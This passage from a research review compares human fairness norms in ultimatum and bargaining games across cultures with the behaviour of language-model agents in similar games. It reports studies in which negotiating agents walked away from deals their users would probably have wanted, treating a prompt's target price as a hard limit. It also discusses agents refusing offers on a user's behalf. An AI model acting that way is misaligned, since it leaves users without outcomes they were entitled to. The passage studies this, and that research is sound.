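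### Prejudice and unusual norms

If mixed pairs do fail more often, the cause might be prejudice rather than different norms about division. A responder who would accept 30% from a compatriot but refuse it from a foreigner has one norm for her own group and another for outsiders. Hiding the players' nationalities would prevent failures caused by prejudice, but not those caused by different norms about division.

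Goerg and colleagues found little sign of prejudice. Proposers from Jena took part in all three arrangements, and the share they kept did not change reliably when their partners came from further away. In the international groups, proposers offered Palestinian responders about 5 percentage points less than they offered German ones, but the difference was only weakly significant, and the other comparisons showed no significant difference. Responders also treated offers similarly wherever they came from.

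The Malaysian and British players also answered more than 200 questions from the World Values Survey, an international poll of people's values. The Malaysians were more likely to say they did not want neighbours such as immigrants or people of another race, yet they made larger offers. This attitude was not among the significant predictors of offers or refusals. That result is less convincing because some of the games were between compatriots, and a dislike of outsiders should not affect those games.

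Other attitudes help explain whether offers match what responders will accept. Proposers with "post-materialist" values, who rank things like free speech above economic growth, offered less, but responders with these values also refused less, so a group of such people would make lower offers without many more refusals. Proposers who tolerated fare-dodging and tax evasion also offered less, but responders who tolerated them refused more, so people with these attitudes would fail to agree more often, even among themselves.

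Palestinian responders were the clearest exception to the usual pattern. They refused offers of 60 tokens or more at rates between 33 and 64%, although 60 tokens was at least half of the total. Goerg and colleagues could not explain this. They thought it unlikely that the students had misunderstood the game or cared too little about the money, and also considered that the students might have doubted the experiment was real. If the refusals expressed a norm, as similar refusals do among the Au and the Gnau, a foreign proposer could not avoid them by offering more.

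### When each side's norm favours itself

The players in these games were mostly dividing money that neither side had a special claim to. Buchan and colleagues studied Japanese and American students who had opposite ideas about what was fair. The 168 students, from Tokyo University and the University of Pennsylvania, played an ultimatum game as buyers and sellers. Each buyer stated an offer out of 1,000 units, and each seller stated the least he or she would accept. Each student played ten rounds, each with a new anonymous partner from the same country.

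In half of the games, a buyer whose offer failed still received 200 units while the seller received nothing, which gave the buyer more bargaining power. American buyers and sellers both thought the fair amount for the seller was lower in these games than in the ordinary version, while Japanese buyers and sellers both thought it was higher. Buchan and colleagues attribute the Japanese view to *amae*, a norm that makes the stronger party in a relationship partly responsible for the weaker one.

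On average, American buyers in the stronger position thought it fair to offer 383 of the 1,000 units and keep 617, while Japanese sellers in the weaker position thought it fair to demand 497. Together, the shares they considered fair exceeded the total by 114 units. The buyers actually offered 400, 17 more than they thought fair, and the sellers would accept 436, 61 less than they thought fair. If they had met, the average buyer and the average seller would still have missed a deal by 36 units.

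With the nationalities reversed, the two sides would have claimed less than the total. Japanese buyers thought the seller should get 518 units, while American sellers thought it fair to demand 417. The table shows what players actually offered and demanded, on average, when the buyer had more power. The last column is an estimate of how often each pairing would fail if players met at random and their offers and demands followed bell curves with the reported spread.

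| Buyer | Seller | Average offer | Average demand | Estimated failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| American | American | 400 | 333 | 33% |
| Japanese | Japanese | 458 | 436 | 40% |
| American | Japanese | 400 | 436 | 62% |
| Japanese | American | 458 | 333 | 16% |

The percentages are rough, and the two mixed pairings never took place, but the result resembles the one for the Machiguenga and the Hadza. The American buyer and the Japanese seller would fail to agree much more often than either same-nation pair, while the Japanese buyer and the American seller would fail much less often. The failure rate averages 39% for the mixed pairs and 37% for the same-nation pairs. In the ordinary game, where neither side had an advantage, the average offer from each country's buyers exceeded the average demand of both countries' sellers.

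In the pairing that fails most often, each side believes in a norm that favours it. Buchan and colleagues found that people followed their idea of fairness mainly when it was in their interest. The correlation between the offer players thought fair and the offer they made was 0.47 for American buyers and 0.45 for Japanese sellers, both of whom gained from their norms. It was not significant for Japanese buyers or American sellers, whose norms would have cost them money. More than half the players in each of these last two groups asked for more than they considered fair, compared with about a quarter in the groups whose norms favoured them.

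The players stated their beliefs after bargaining, so some may have adjusted them to justify what they had done. Buchan and colleagues reply that this should have produced a positive correlation in every group. But people have less reason to invent a justification for a norm that costs them money, so the reply does not fully remove the doubt.

People who share a culture can also develop self-serving ideas of fairness. *Explaining Bargaining Impasse* (Babcock and Loewenstein, 1997) describes an experiment in which pairs negotiated a settlement to a lawsuit over a motorcycle accident. One player represented the injured motorcyclist and the other the driver, and delay cost both of them money. When players learned their roles before reading about the case, 28% of pairs failed to settle, compared with 6% when they learned their roles afterwards. Both groups read the same documents, so the difference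 came from knowing their roles as they read.

Knowing one's role raised the failure rate by 22 percentage points, about twice the increase estimated above for the Machiguenga and American students. A high failure rate in mixed pairs therefore shows that norms caused the failures only if same-society pairs in the same roles fail less often. Culture and self-interest can also reinforce each other, as when norms give a Japanese seller with little bargaining power a respectable argument for a larger share and an American buyer one for refusing it.

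### Misunderstanding in negotiations

Players in an ultimatum game cannot explain themselves, so poor communication cannot be confused with a difference in norms. Real negotiators talk and can misunderstand each other. *Inter- and Intracultural Negotiation* (Brett and Okumura, 1998) compared American, Japanese and mixed pairs who had to agree on several issues at once. The mixed pairs understood each other's priorities less well than either kind of same-nation pair, and their agreements had less total value. They lost money through these worse deals rather than through deadlock.

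Negotiators may also adapt to each other. *Negotiation Behavior When Cultures Collide* (Adair, Okumura and Brett, 2001) found that Japanese negotiators usually conveyed information indirectly to other Japanese but more directly to Americans. The Americans were direct with everyone. This shows that people sometimes change their domestic habits in international negotiations, though a style of talking is easier to change than an idea of a fair share.

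People can also misunderstand each other without talking. *In Wrong Anticipation* (Goerg, Hennig-Schmidt and colleagues, 2016) reports an experiment in which 400 students in Germany, Israel and Palestine played an investment game, where one player decides how much money to risk by sending it to another. Each country had its own standard for how much to send. Players predicted their compatriots' behaviour well but foreigners' behaviour badly, because they assumed that foreigners followed their own country's standard.

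A player who receives less than expected from a foreign investor may suspect discrimination, even when the investor sends everyone the same amount. In bargaining, this mistake could lead a responder to refuse an offer that only reflects a different norm, because an offer that seems to single the responder out looks especially unkind.

The evidence only weakly supports the third premise in its general form, that people with different norms agree less often when they meet. The experiments with real mixed groups found few failures to agree, but most involved students with similar norms, and none paired people as different as American students and the Machiguenga. The calculations better support a narrower claim, that failures become much more common when a proposer used to making low offers meets a responder not used to receiving them, or when each side believes in a principle that favours it.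 Reversing the two groups' roles usually makes agreement easier.

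## Fairness in the choices of single AI models

The argument's fourth premise is that AI systems acquire different fairness norms from their data, language or developer. The simplest test is to describe an ultimatum or dictator game to one model and record what it offers or accepts. The partner is fixed or exists only in the prompt, so the result does not depend on how a second model bargains.

A model loses no money by refusing an offer in such a test, even when the prompt says the money is real. *Interpreting and Steering LLM Agents for Social Simulations* (2026), for example, uses a prompt that describes the 100 tokens at stake as having real monetary value. The results can show which divisions a model picks, but they are weaker evidence for the fifth premise, that it would hold to those divisions with a user's money.

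Researchers also measure a model's minimum acceptable offer in different ways. One prompt presents a specific offer, while *Modeling Human Behavior with Type Vectors Using AI* (2026) asks the model to name the smallest part of $100 it would accept. *Decision and Gender Biases in Large Language Models* (2025) repeats each game 100 times, finds the lowest offer that the model accepts more than half the time, and converts this switching point into the envy weight *a* from Fehr and Schmidt's model. Under their formula, switching at 30% gives a weight of 0.75. How the question is asked affects how often people refuse, and it may affect models too, so figures from different studies are hard to compare.

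### Offers

In *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions*, Bin Tareaf (2026) had twelve open-weight models divide 100 points. Most of them played 300 games under a neutral prompt. The proposer had to choose a split before the responder, a copy of the same model, answered.

| Developer | Model | Mean offer |
|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | Qwen3-32B | 49% |
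| Alibaba | Qwen3-14B | 50% |
| Alibaba | Qwen3-8B | 22% |
| Alibaba | Qwen3-4B | 50% |
| Alibaba | Qwen2.5-14B | 40% |
| Alibaba | Qwen2.5-7B | 60% |
| Alibaba | Qwen1.5-7B | 50% |
| Google | Gemma2-9B | 22% |
| Microsoft | Phi3-mini | 49% |
| Mistral AI | Mistral-7B | 51% |
| Meta | Llama3.1-8B | 47% |
| DeepSeek | R1-7B | 20% |

Seven of the twelve models offered between 47 and 51%, more than the human average of 40%. The other five ranged from 20 to 60%, a wider range than the 32 points across the fifteen small-scale societies. But the developer doesn't seem to explain these differences. Alibaba's models alone cover almost the whole range, and among its four Qwen3 models, three offered about half while the fourth offered 22%. If a developer's data or home country determined the norm, its models should make more similar offers.

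All twelve models ran on a single consumer graphics card and are much weaker than the models a company would choose as a negotiator in late 2026. A low offer from a model this small may come from a poor grasp of the game.

In the dictator game, where one player divides the money and the other can't refuse, models are more generous than people. Einwiller, Ghosh Dastidar and colleagues (2025), in *Benevolent Dictators?*, tested eight models from eight developers: DeepSeek V3, Claude 3 Haiku, Grok 3 mini, Gemini 2.0 Flash, GPT-4.1 mini, Llama 3 70B, Qwen 2.5 7B and Mixtral 8x7B. They wrote the instructions in ten neutral wordings and collected up to 100 answers per model in each setting. Most models usually split the money equally, whereas people give away about 28% on average. When models didn't split it equally, they mostly gave away more than half, and Grok, Gemini and Llama often gave away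 most of the money. Qwen was the exception and kept the larger share more often than the others did.

Araujo and Uhlig (2026), in *How Does AI Distribute the Pie?*, varied the size of the stake and told models whether they faced a human or an AI. Some models came close to the money-maximising prediction, some played like people, and some offered more than half. Choices differed between models but were predictable given the stake and the type of player. A model may therefore treat people and other AI systems differently, so a test with a human partner may not predict how it treats another agent.

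### Refusals

Models differ even more as responders. Bin Tareaf gave each model a fixed series of offers between 10 and 50 points, with twenty games for each amount. Qwen3-8B accepted all of them. Gemma2-9B and Qwen1.5-7B refused almost all of them, although accepting would always have earned them points. As a proposer, Gemma2-9B offered 22 points on average, so it refused offers like its own. Other models had a cut-off, as people do. Qwen3-14B refused offers up to about 25 points, and two of the Qwen2.5 models refused offers up to about 33.

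In a second version, a responder who refused received 40 points, so a model that maximizes its own points should refuse anything below 40. R1-7B, the only one of the twelve that reasoned at length before answering, did this almost perfectly. The Qwen3 models can reason too, but Bin Tareaf had switched that mode off. Qwen3-14B raised its cut-off from 25 to 33, closer to 40. Qwen2.5-14B lowered its cut-off from 33 to 10, even though refusing had become more rewarding. Qwen3-8B still accepted everything, including 10 points when refusing would have given it 40.

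Bin Tareaf treats such choices as a failure to respond to the payoffs, which is the most likely explanation for models this small, but not the only one. If the proposer still gets nothing after a refusal, accepting 10 gives the two players 100 points in total, while refusing gives them 40. A responder who followed the utilitarian rule would accept every offer in both versions, as Qwen3-8B did, but so would a model that ignored the numbers.

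In *When Artificial Minds Negotiate*, Ferraz, Olah and colleagues (2025) asked 17 open models to accept or refuse a single offer of €8 out of €40. On average, the models accepted 75 to 92% of the time, depending on the personality the prompt gave them. Students refuse such offers about half the time, so these models were more willing than people to take a poor deal over no deal. This counts against the fifth premise, although some models always chose the same answer, which the averages don't show.

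### Pretraining and post-training

A language model gets its behaviour in three stages, and a fairness norm could enter at any of them. In pretraining, the model learns to predict a very large body of text, which includes moral advice, haggling and many accounts of the ultimatum game. In post-training, the developer adjusts the model with chosen examples and ratings of its answers, usually to make it helpful and harmless. Whoever deploys the model then adds instructions.

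Singh (2026), in *Conditional Graph Diffusion for Negotiation Support*, writes that fairness in language models' bargaining emerges from pretraining, and credits this finding to Bhattacharya and colleagues. Their study, *Evaluating Negotiation Capabilities of Large Language Models* (2025), had models play a one-shot ultimatum game and an open-ended bargaining game. The claim is plausible, but games between finished models can't establish where their fairness came from, because those models have been through both pretraining and post-training. To separate the effects of the two, a researcher would have to play the same games with a model before and after post-training.

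In 2017, Lewis and colleagues built a system that divides a set of objects through dialogue, using simpler neural networks than today's models. Singh compares two versions of it. The first only imitated human negotiators, and the two sides' payoffs, on a scale from 0 to 1, differed by about 0.01. The second was trained further to maximise its own score, and the difference grew to about 0.26. Training a modern agent to win negotiations could similarly remove much of the fairness it had picked up from text.

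Models might also remember how people play the ultimatum game. Bin Tareaf's second version tests for this, because a model with a memorised cut-off of about a third would accept offers between that and 40, while a model that calculated its cut-off as 40 would refuse them. Qwen3-32B had no clear cut-off in the ordinary game. When refusing earned 40 points, it began to refuse offers up to 30 but accepted 33 and 37, which left it 7 and 3 points worse off than refusing. This fits an imperfect memory of human results better than a calculation. But only one of the twelve models showed this pattern clearly, so memory of the published game can't explain most of the refusals.

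Evidence about post-training is mostly indirect. In *Effects of Theory of Mind and Prosocial Beliefs on Steering Human-Aligned Behaviors*, Yadav, Lan and colleagues (2025) told six models, including GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 70B, to be greedy, fair or selfless in repeated rounds of bargaining. The greedy and selfless agents nearly always chose strategies that matched their instructions, but their divisions were less extreme than the researchers expected. The researchers suggest that post-training on human preferences made the divisions more moderate. But they had only roughly estimated the shares they expected, such as at least 70% for a greedy proposer.

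Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues (2026), in *Sparks of Rationality*, offer a similar explanation for an odd pricing result. People usually ask more for an object they own than they would pay to get it, but the small model Qwen3-4B asked for less. The researchers suspect that training for helpfulness made fair pricing its default. An agent with this habit would be a poor seller but easy to reach a deal with.

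Letting a model reason at length may instead make its choices more self-interested. Tak and colleagues found that models that reasoned before answering tended to maximise expected gains unless told otherwise. In Bin Tareaf's experiment, R1-7B tracked the payoffs best and also made the lowest offers. If this holds for stronger models, a reasoning agent may propose harsher splits and accept any offer better than its alternative, with little regard for any fairness norm.

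### System prompts, personas and moods

A system prompt is text that the developer or deployer puts before the conversation and that the user usually doesn't see. Einwiller and colleagues tried eight of them on each model. Short ones such as "You are a helpful assistant" made little difference to most models. A long prompt written for DeepSeek's chatbot made several models more generous, including Gemini and GPT, and so did one written for Grok. The prompt written for Claude had no clear effect on any model. The paper is inconsistent about Llama, which it lists both among the models that changed and among those that didn't.

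None of these prompts was about dividing money, so a company could unknowingly change how its agent shares a sum by editing instructions on another subject. Wording also affected Gemini, which gave away much more when the money was in "BTC" than when it was in "Bitcoin". Gemini became more generous as the amounts grew, while people become less generous. DeepSeek and Claude stayed close to an equal split throughout.

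Personas, which instruct a model to act as a certain kind of character, have a much larger effect. Ferraz and colleagues wrote five based on the "dark factor" of personality, which measures how readily someone pursues their own interests at others' expense. The mildest persona prioritises fairness and cooperation, and the harshest is ruthless and willing to hurt people. Proposers could offer either €20 or €8 of the €40. The share offering €20 fell from 91% with the mildest persona to 17% with the harshest, a steeper fall than among people with the corresponding dark factor scores.

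The same personas hardly changed how models responded to the €8. Even with the most selfish persona, at least 8% of responders turned the money down. This doesn't prove that a fairness norm still influenced them despite the instruction, because a character who enjoys hurting others also has a reason to refuse. The comparison with people doesn't resolve this, because the paper reports in one place that people with high scores refuse unfair offers more often and in another that they refuse them less often.

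In *Understanding the Mechanism of Altruism in Large Language Models*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) looked inside Meta's Llama-3.1-8B for the source of a persona's effect. In the dictator game, the model gave away an average of 46.4% with a neutral prompt, 49.1% when told to be generous and 22.1% when told to be selfish. The generous and selfish prompts differed by a single word, so any systematic difference in the model's internal activity had to come from that word.

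The researchers used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that represents a model's internal activity as a large set of features, only a few of which are active at a time. Many features correspond to a recognisable idea, such as splitting or equality. The researchers selected the 2,048 features that differed most between the generous and selfish prompts, about one in 4,000 of the total. To test whether these features caused the giving, they ran the generous prompt but set the features to their values under the selfish prompt.

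Changing all 2,048 features moved the model's gifts towards the selfish persona's level. The researchers then changed smaller groups separately and found the effect concentrated in 328 features that were most active on problems requiring several steps of reasoning. Changing these alone cut giving by 10.3 percentage points, more than a third of the gap between the two personas. Changing 328 features chosen at random from the candidates that belonged to no clear group cut it by only 0.6 points.

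Zhang and colleagues then combined the features into a single direction that they could turn up or down with no persona in the prompt. Turning it up moved the model towards an equal split, and turning it down moved it towards giving nothing. The same adjustment raised or lowered both its offers in the ultimatum game and the minimum it would accept, but barely changed its answers to arithmetic puzzles. With the direction turned up, the model gave more and demanded more, as if it cared about equal shares, whereas a model that had only become kinder should accept smaller offers. At least in this model, something like a fairness principle affects both what it offers and what it accepts, and one word in the prompt can largely remove its effect.

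Emotions can also change how often a model refuses. Tak and colleagues gave Qwen3-4B a series of unfair offers after inducing an emotion, either by describing it in the prompt or by adjusting the model's internal activity. The model refused more often when the emotion was sadness or disgust, as people do. With the prompt method, the model's written reasoning was calm and treated the emotion as an instruction. In a gambling task, it reasoned that the user wanted it to show fear, so it should avoid the gamble. Refusals produced this way probably reflect how the model's training text describes sad people, and a deployer could remove them by deleting the description of the emotion from the prompt.

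### Language

If models learned a society's norms from its texts, prompting them in different languages might bring out different norms. In *Payoff scaling shapes cooperation in LLM agents across languages*, Han, Huynh and colleagues (2026) had five commercial models play ten rounds of a prisoner's dilemma in English, French, Vietnamese, Chinese and Arabic. In this game, each player does better by betraying the other, though both do better if neither betrays than if both do. The results are only indirectly about fairness, because the players don't divide money and each model played against a copy of itself.

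The researchers multiplied all the penalties in the game by factors from 0.01 to 1,000. This changes the stakes but not the relative merits of the choices, so a player who cares only about the penalties should behave the same at every scale. Every model changed its behaviour. Grok 4.20 cooperated in 27% of decisions at one scale and 91% at another, while Claude Haiku 4.5 stayed between 37 and 45%. Each model's behaviour varied about twice as much in its most sensitive language as in its least sensitive one. English was the most sensitive language for four of the five models.

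Han and colleagues warn against reading this as a cultural difference. The Arabic and Chinese prompts described the outcomes as penalties but then told the model to maximise its reward. The prompts in the other three languages did not have this mismatch. The researchers therefore treat the five versions as different prompts. The language that produced the most cooperation also varied from model to model, which would be surprising if each language brought out its own norm.

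The same experiment shows that personas can be unreliable. Qwen3 235B and Grok cooperated more when told "You are selfish" than when told "You are cooperative", whatever the stakes. Claude and Gemini did so only when the penalties were very small. The researchers leave the cause open. The game was set in a criminal interrogation, so the models may have taken "cooperative" to mean helping the police by betraying a partner.

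### Whose idea of fairness

By default, models give away more in the dictator game than people usually do, and their choices are closer to what people consider appropriate. In *Do people expect different behavior from large language models* (Niszczota and Antoniou, 2026), 1,153 British participants rated every possible split of £10, and they rated the equal split most appropriate. People write about fairness more often than they record their own stinginess, so a model trained on text may learn the standard without the usual lapses. Ratings in post-training would probably also push it toward that standard.

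This default does not show which country's values a model has taken on, because an even split is a common ideal in many places when nobody has earned the money. Choices between luck and merit would be more informative, since Norwegian and Chinese spectators differed widely on them. Even those results might not be stable, because Han and colleagues cite evidence that the cultural values models express shift with the prompt. Bin Tareaf also cites work that found demographic biases when models were used in place of survey respondents.

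### A common default or the deployer's choice

These results allow two readings of the fourth premise. The first is that models are too alike to clash. Developers train them on overlapping text that describes the ultimatum game and its usual outcome, so they tend towards the same equal split. *How Does AI Distribute the Pie?* (2026), a brief from the University of Chicago's Becker Friedman Institute on Araujo and Uhlig's study, also suggests that training on human text may explain why some models play like people. This reading fits most offers and gifts under neutral prompts, but it fits refusals badly, since some models accepted everything and others almost nothing.

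On the second reading, a model has no significant norm of its own, and the deployer chooses one by writing the prompt. The persona results support this strongly for offers but less well for refusals, which barely changed in Ferraz and colleagues' experiment. Deployers also have less control than "chooses" suggests, since a currency abbreviation can make a model more generous and an instruction to be selfish can make it more cooperative.

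The two readings are compatible if most models start from an equal split and the prompt moves them away from it. Suppose two companies use models from different developers and give them neutral instructions. When dividing a simple sum of money, both agents will probably propose something near half. If one company then tells its agent to be ruthless, that agent's offers may drop to 20%, and this might happen even if both companies used the same model. In simple divisions, a clash of norms between agents is therefore more likely to come from their deployers' instructions than from where the models were trained.

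The fourth premise holds in the weak sense that AI systems propose and accept different divisions. There is much less evidence for the causes it gives. Models from one developer differ from each other as much as models from different developers do, the effect of language is confounded with that of wording, and nobody has yet traced a model's offer to the norms of a particular society.

### Refusing on a user's behalf

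If the prompt matters this much, then what deployers and users want from an agent matters too. Niszczota and Antoniou asked 1,505 Americans how appropriate it would be to refuse each possible offer from 0 to 10 in the ultimatum game. Participants earned a bonus if their answer matched the most common one, which encouraged them to report the general view and not just their own. Some rated refusals by a human responder, and others rated refusals by a language model that a person had asked to decide for them. The two groups' ratings did not differ significantly for any offer. People evidently don't think a machine oversteps its role by refusing money on someone's behalf.

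Participants judged machines more strictly than people when the machine made the division. In the British experiment, they rated a model's split as less appropriate than the same split by a person whenever the recipient got £7 or less. Even an equal split scored about 0.2 points lower, on a scale from −1 to 1, when a model made it. In the American experiment, participants found it somewhat more appropriate to refuse an offer from a machine than from a person, but only for offers of 6 or more out of 10. For low offers, where a refusal would punish unfairness, it didn't matter whether the offer came from a machine or a person.

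Actual responders may be less even-handed. Niszczota and Antoniou cite a 2025 experiment by Dvorak and colleagues in which people raised their minimum acceptable offer when a language model made the proposal. Earlier experiments had found that people were more lenient towards offers picked by a computer. A likely reason for the difference is that a random device has no stake in the outcome, while a model bargaining for a client represents someone who gains from a low offer.

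The American ratings suggest that few people would be offended if a company deployed an agent that refuses unfair offers, but they don't show that the company's customers would want one. Niszczota and Antoniou mention research on self-driving cars, in which people agreed that a car should sacrifice its driver to save more lives but didn't want to own such a car. A seller might likewise approve of agents that turn down insulting offers and still tell her own to take the best price it can get.

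## How often AI agents fail to agree with each other

Most models offer close to half when they divide a simple sum of money, and two models usually reach agreement in short games. Sinha, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *The Language of Bargaining*, paired different models in 4,320 games, and in the English ultimatum games responders accepted 93.1% of the time. Longer negotiations over a price or a contract fail much more often. In the worst case among the recent experiments, two copies of the same model reached a deal only 11% of the time.

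As with people, a high failure rate supports the argument's third premise only if agents with the same norms fail less often in the same task. Agents can also fail to agree for reasons unrelated to norms, such as vague instructions or a poor understanding of the rules.

### Short games

Sinha and colleagues used OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o and Anthropic's Claude 3 Haiku and Claude 3.5 Haiku, which are all several generations old. In *PieArena*, Zhu, Cui and colleagues (2026) found that the later GPT-5 matched or outperformed trained business-school students at negotiation, so today's agents may bargain quite differently from these four.

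Every model played each of the other three in both roles. Each pairing played 30 rounds of each of three games in English, Hindi, Gujarati and Punjabi, which gives 360 planned rounds per game in each language. Both players in a round used the same language. The table shows the results for the ultimatum game, and its last column adds the two players' average payoffs.

| Language | Accepted | Average first offer | Joint payoff |
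|---|---|---|---|
| English | 93.1% | 43.3 | 98.3 |
| Hindi | 88.3% | 45.1 | 96.4 |
| Punjabi | 86.7% | 38.0 | 96.7 |
| Gujarati | 84.4% | 43.2 | 93.9 |

These refusal rates, from 7 to 16%, are no higher than the 16% average for people across 25 countries. The joint payoffs in the last column suggest that even fewer games ended with nothing for either player. If the players had 100 units to divide and every refusal left both with zero, the joint payoff in English could be at most 93.1. It was 98.3, so some games counted as refusals must have ended in a division, probably because players could make counter-offers. The English games lasted 2.55 rounds on average. If so, only about 2% of the English games and 6% of the Gujarati games left both players with nothing.

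In the second game, a seller and a buyer haggled over a price. The buyer's maximum was 20 units above the seller's minimum, so a deal was always possible, and the models reached one in 97 to 100% of games. These rates leave out some planned games, from 10 in English to 52 in Punjabi. If all the missing Punjabi games had ended without a deal, the rate would fall from 99% to 85%. In the third game, agents swapped two kinds of resources and agreed in 90 to 92% of games in every language.

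A refused offer does little harm when the players can try again. In *Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining*, Qian, Zhu and colleagues (2026) had groups of three trade coloured chips that were worth different amounts to different players. Each group had nine chances to propose a trade. Some groups were made up of people (216 in all), some of copies of GPT-4o, and some of copies of Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro. The rest were made up of Bayesian agents, which are programs that estimate what the chips are worth to the other players, update the estimate after every response, and propose the trade with the highest expected gain.

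The Bayesian agents asked for more chips than they gave, and the others often refused. Yet they captured 74 to 80% of the largest total gain that trading could produce without making anyone worse off. People and GPT-4o captured between 54 and 69%, and Gemini 42 to 45%. The language models offered generous trades, sometimes at a loss to themselves, and other copies of the same model usually accepted. A group's acceptance rate therefore doesn't show how much of the possible gain it captured.

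People in this experiment tended to offer one chip for one chip, even though the chips differed in value. That looks like a fairness norm, and it differs from how both kinds of program bargained. But Qian and colleagues never mixed the groups, so their results don't show what happens when a player who expects an even swap meets one who always asks for more.

### Copies of one model that fail to agree

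The clearest case of frequent failure to agree comes from two nearly identical agents. In *Cross-Lingual Persona Effects in LLM Negotiation*, Eom and Khandwekar (2026) had copies of Gemini 3.6 Flash haggle over 12 items from a set of American classified ads, including cars, phones and flats. Each agent received the listing price and a private target price. The seller opened at the listing price, and the two took turns until one accepted, one walked away or they reached 16 turns.

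The researchers varied the language of the negotiation (English or Korean), whether the seller was told it needed cash quickly, and the buyer's instructions. The buyer was told to be cooperative and concede readily, told to be "headstrong" and concede slowly, or given no special instruction ("neutral"). The researchers ran each combination three times, for a total of 432 negotiations, and dropped two for technical reasons. The table shows how often the agents reached a deal.

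| Buyer | Seller needs cash | English | Korean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperative | no | 100% | 97% |
| Cooperative | yes | 97% | 100% |
| Neutral | no | 11% | 50% |
| Neutral | yes | 39% | 97% |
| Headstrong | no | 14% | 28% |
| Headstrong | yes | 54% | 92% |

Overall, the agents agreed in 52.5% of the English negotiations and 77.3% of the Korean ones. The lowest agreement rate, 11.1%, occurred when neutral English buyers faced sellers in no hurry. Of those 36 negotiations, 32 ended with one side walking away. The buyer left in 28 of those 32, typically within eight turns. Eom and Khandwekar found that these buyers had treated their private target as a hard limit.

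Suppose the seller of a bicycle hopes to get $95 and the buyer hopes to pay $70. A person told to aim for $70 will usually understand that paying $80 may still be better than not getting the bicycle. An agent that refuses to pay more than $70 can only get a deal if the seller accepts $25 less than they hoped for.

A conflict of norms isn't needed to explain this breakdown. Both sides ran the same model in the same language, and a buyer can walk away at $71 because its instructions mention $70, without judging $71 unfair. The result was a deadlock only if the user would have paid more. The instructions called the number a target, which suggests that many of these buyers walked away from deals their users would have wanted.

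The buyers' behaviour bears on the fifth premise, that AI systems hold to their norms even when doing so leaves them worse off. Gemini did hold firm to its user's detriment, but it was holding to a number in its prompt rather than to a norm. A deployer could probably prevent much of this by stating the user's actual limit. The headstrong buyers provide weak evidence for this. Their instructions were to concede "only when it seems necessary to avoid losing the deal entirely", which implies that losing the deal is worse than paying more. In English, they reached deals somewhat more often than neutral buyers (34% against 25%), but in Korean they did so less often (60% against 74%), so the clause explains the results only partly.

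Cooperative buyers almost always got a deal, but on poor terms for their users. When the English seller was in no hurry, the average price was 94% of the way from the buyer's target to the seller's. When Korean sellers who needed cash faced neutral buyers, it was only 4% of the way. Agreement was high in these cases because one side gave up nearly everything, and a user on that side might have preferred no deal.

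Eom and Khandwekar repeated the whole experiment with copies of Alibaba's Qwen3.7 Flash. These agents reached a deal in 42% of negotiations, compared with 65% for Gemini. Even the cooperative Qwen buyers failed about half the time in English. Two models with the same instructions can therefore differ by more than 20 percentage points in how often they reach a deal with their own copies.

### Changing the language

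Gemini's opening offers as a buyer were nearly the same in English and Korean, but Korean-speaking sellers later came down further, by about a third of the distance between the two targets. They also softened their refusals more often, in 12% of cases compared with 4% in English. Another AI model judged which refusals were softened. Eom and Khandwekar do not claim that politeness caused the extra agreements.

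Translation could also have caused some of the difference. For instance, the Korean version of "headstrong" may sound milder than the English one. Neutral buyers were not told to be headstrong, so that cannot explain their gap, but their prompts still included a translated sentence about the target price. If the Korean phrase for "target price" sounds less strict, the buyer might treat it less strictly. Korean buyers did not abandon the hard limit entirely, however. When the seller was in no hurry, the neutral Korean buyer, rather than the seller, walked away in 13 of 17 breakdowns.

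Qwen's results show the same pattern, but the evidence is weaker. Its agents agreed in 34.7% of English negotiations and 48.6% of Korean ones, a difference of 13.9 percentage points with a 95% interval from 0 to 28.7. In 12 of the Korean negotiations, the agents spoke English instead, but excluding these did not change the estimate.

In the ultimatum games, agents agreed most often in English. Acceptance was lower in Punjabi and Gujarati, apparently for different reasons. Punjabi proposers opened about 5 units lower than English ones, so responders had more low offers to refuse. Gujarati proposers made the same average opening offer as English ones, but refusals were more than twice as common. The Gujarati offers varied more, which would produce more very low ones, and the responders may also have demanded more or understood less. The drop persisted when Sinha and colleagues reworded the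 prompt or wrote it in the language's own script, so it probably does not depend on one particular phrase.

In all of these games, both sides spoke the same language, so the experiments show that agents fail more often in some languages than in others, but not whether a difference in language causes failures. Eom and Khandwekar propose pairing a Korean buyer with an English seller, and an English buyer with a Korean seller. If the Korean effect came entirely from the sellers, an English buyer would agree with a Korean seller about 77% of the time, and a Korean buyer would agree with an English seller about 52% of the time. The average would be the same as for same-language pairs, much as with the Machiguenga and the Hadza, where one mixed pairing did worse and the other better.

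### One model with hundreds of different instructions

Companies that use the same model may still give their agents conflicting instructions. *Advancing AI Negotiations* (Vaccaro, Caosun and colleagues, 2025; published in *PNAS* in 2026) reports the largest test of this, a competition in which 278 people from more than 40 countries each wrote instructions for a negotiating agent. All the agents ran on GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024. In the first round, 254 agents haggled over a used table. In the second, 197 agents negotiated a chair's price, an employment contract and a rental contract. Each agent met every other agent in both roles, for a total of 180,098 negotiations.

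The agents failed to agree in 25% of negotiations over tables, 32% over chairs, 31% over employment contracts and 37% over rental contracts. An agent that failed to agree on an employment or rental contract received 500 points, so the pair had 1,000 in total. Pairs that agreed shared about 4,300 points for an employment contract and about 5,500 for a rental contract. With that much to divide, nearly all the failures in the contract negotiations must have been deadlocks.

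How often an agent reached a deal depended heavily on its instructions. In negotiations over the table, the least successful agent reached a deal 9% of the time and the most successful 96%, although both ran on the same model and faced nearly the same opponents. The researchers had another model score each set of instructions from 0 to 100 for warmth (friendliness and concern for the other side) and dominance (firmness in pursuing one's own interests). Warmer agents reached more deals in all four tasks. The estimates for the chair and the two contracts imply that instructions 50 points warmer would raise a 65% chance of a deal to roughly 75%.

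The study also describes dominant agents as more prone to impasse, but dominance had no reliable effect on the chance of a deal in any of the four tasks. The best evidence that harshness can backfire is a single agent described in MIT Sloan's *Even AI won't tolerate a ruthless negotiator* (2026). Its creator told it to use ruthless tactics and to care only about winning, and other agents routinely walked away from it. They may have been refusing unfair treatment, as people do, or it may never have offered them a price they could accept.

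These results fit the idea that the deployer, more than the developer, determines how an agent divides things. But the competition exaggerates the deployer's influence, because each agent's prompt began by telling it to pretend it had never learned anything about negotiation and to take all its behaviour from the participant's advice. An ordinary company would not include that instruction, so its agent would probably keep more of the model's default behaviour.

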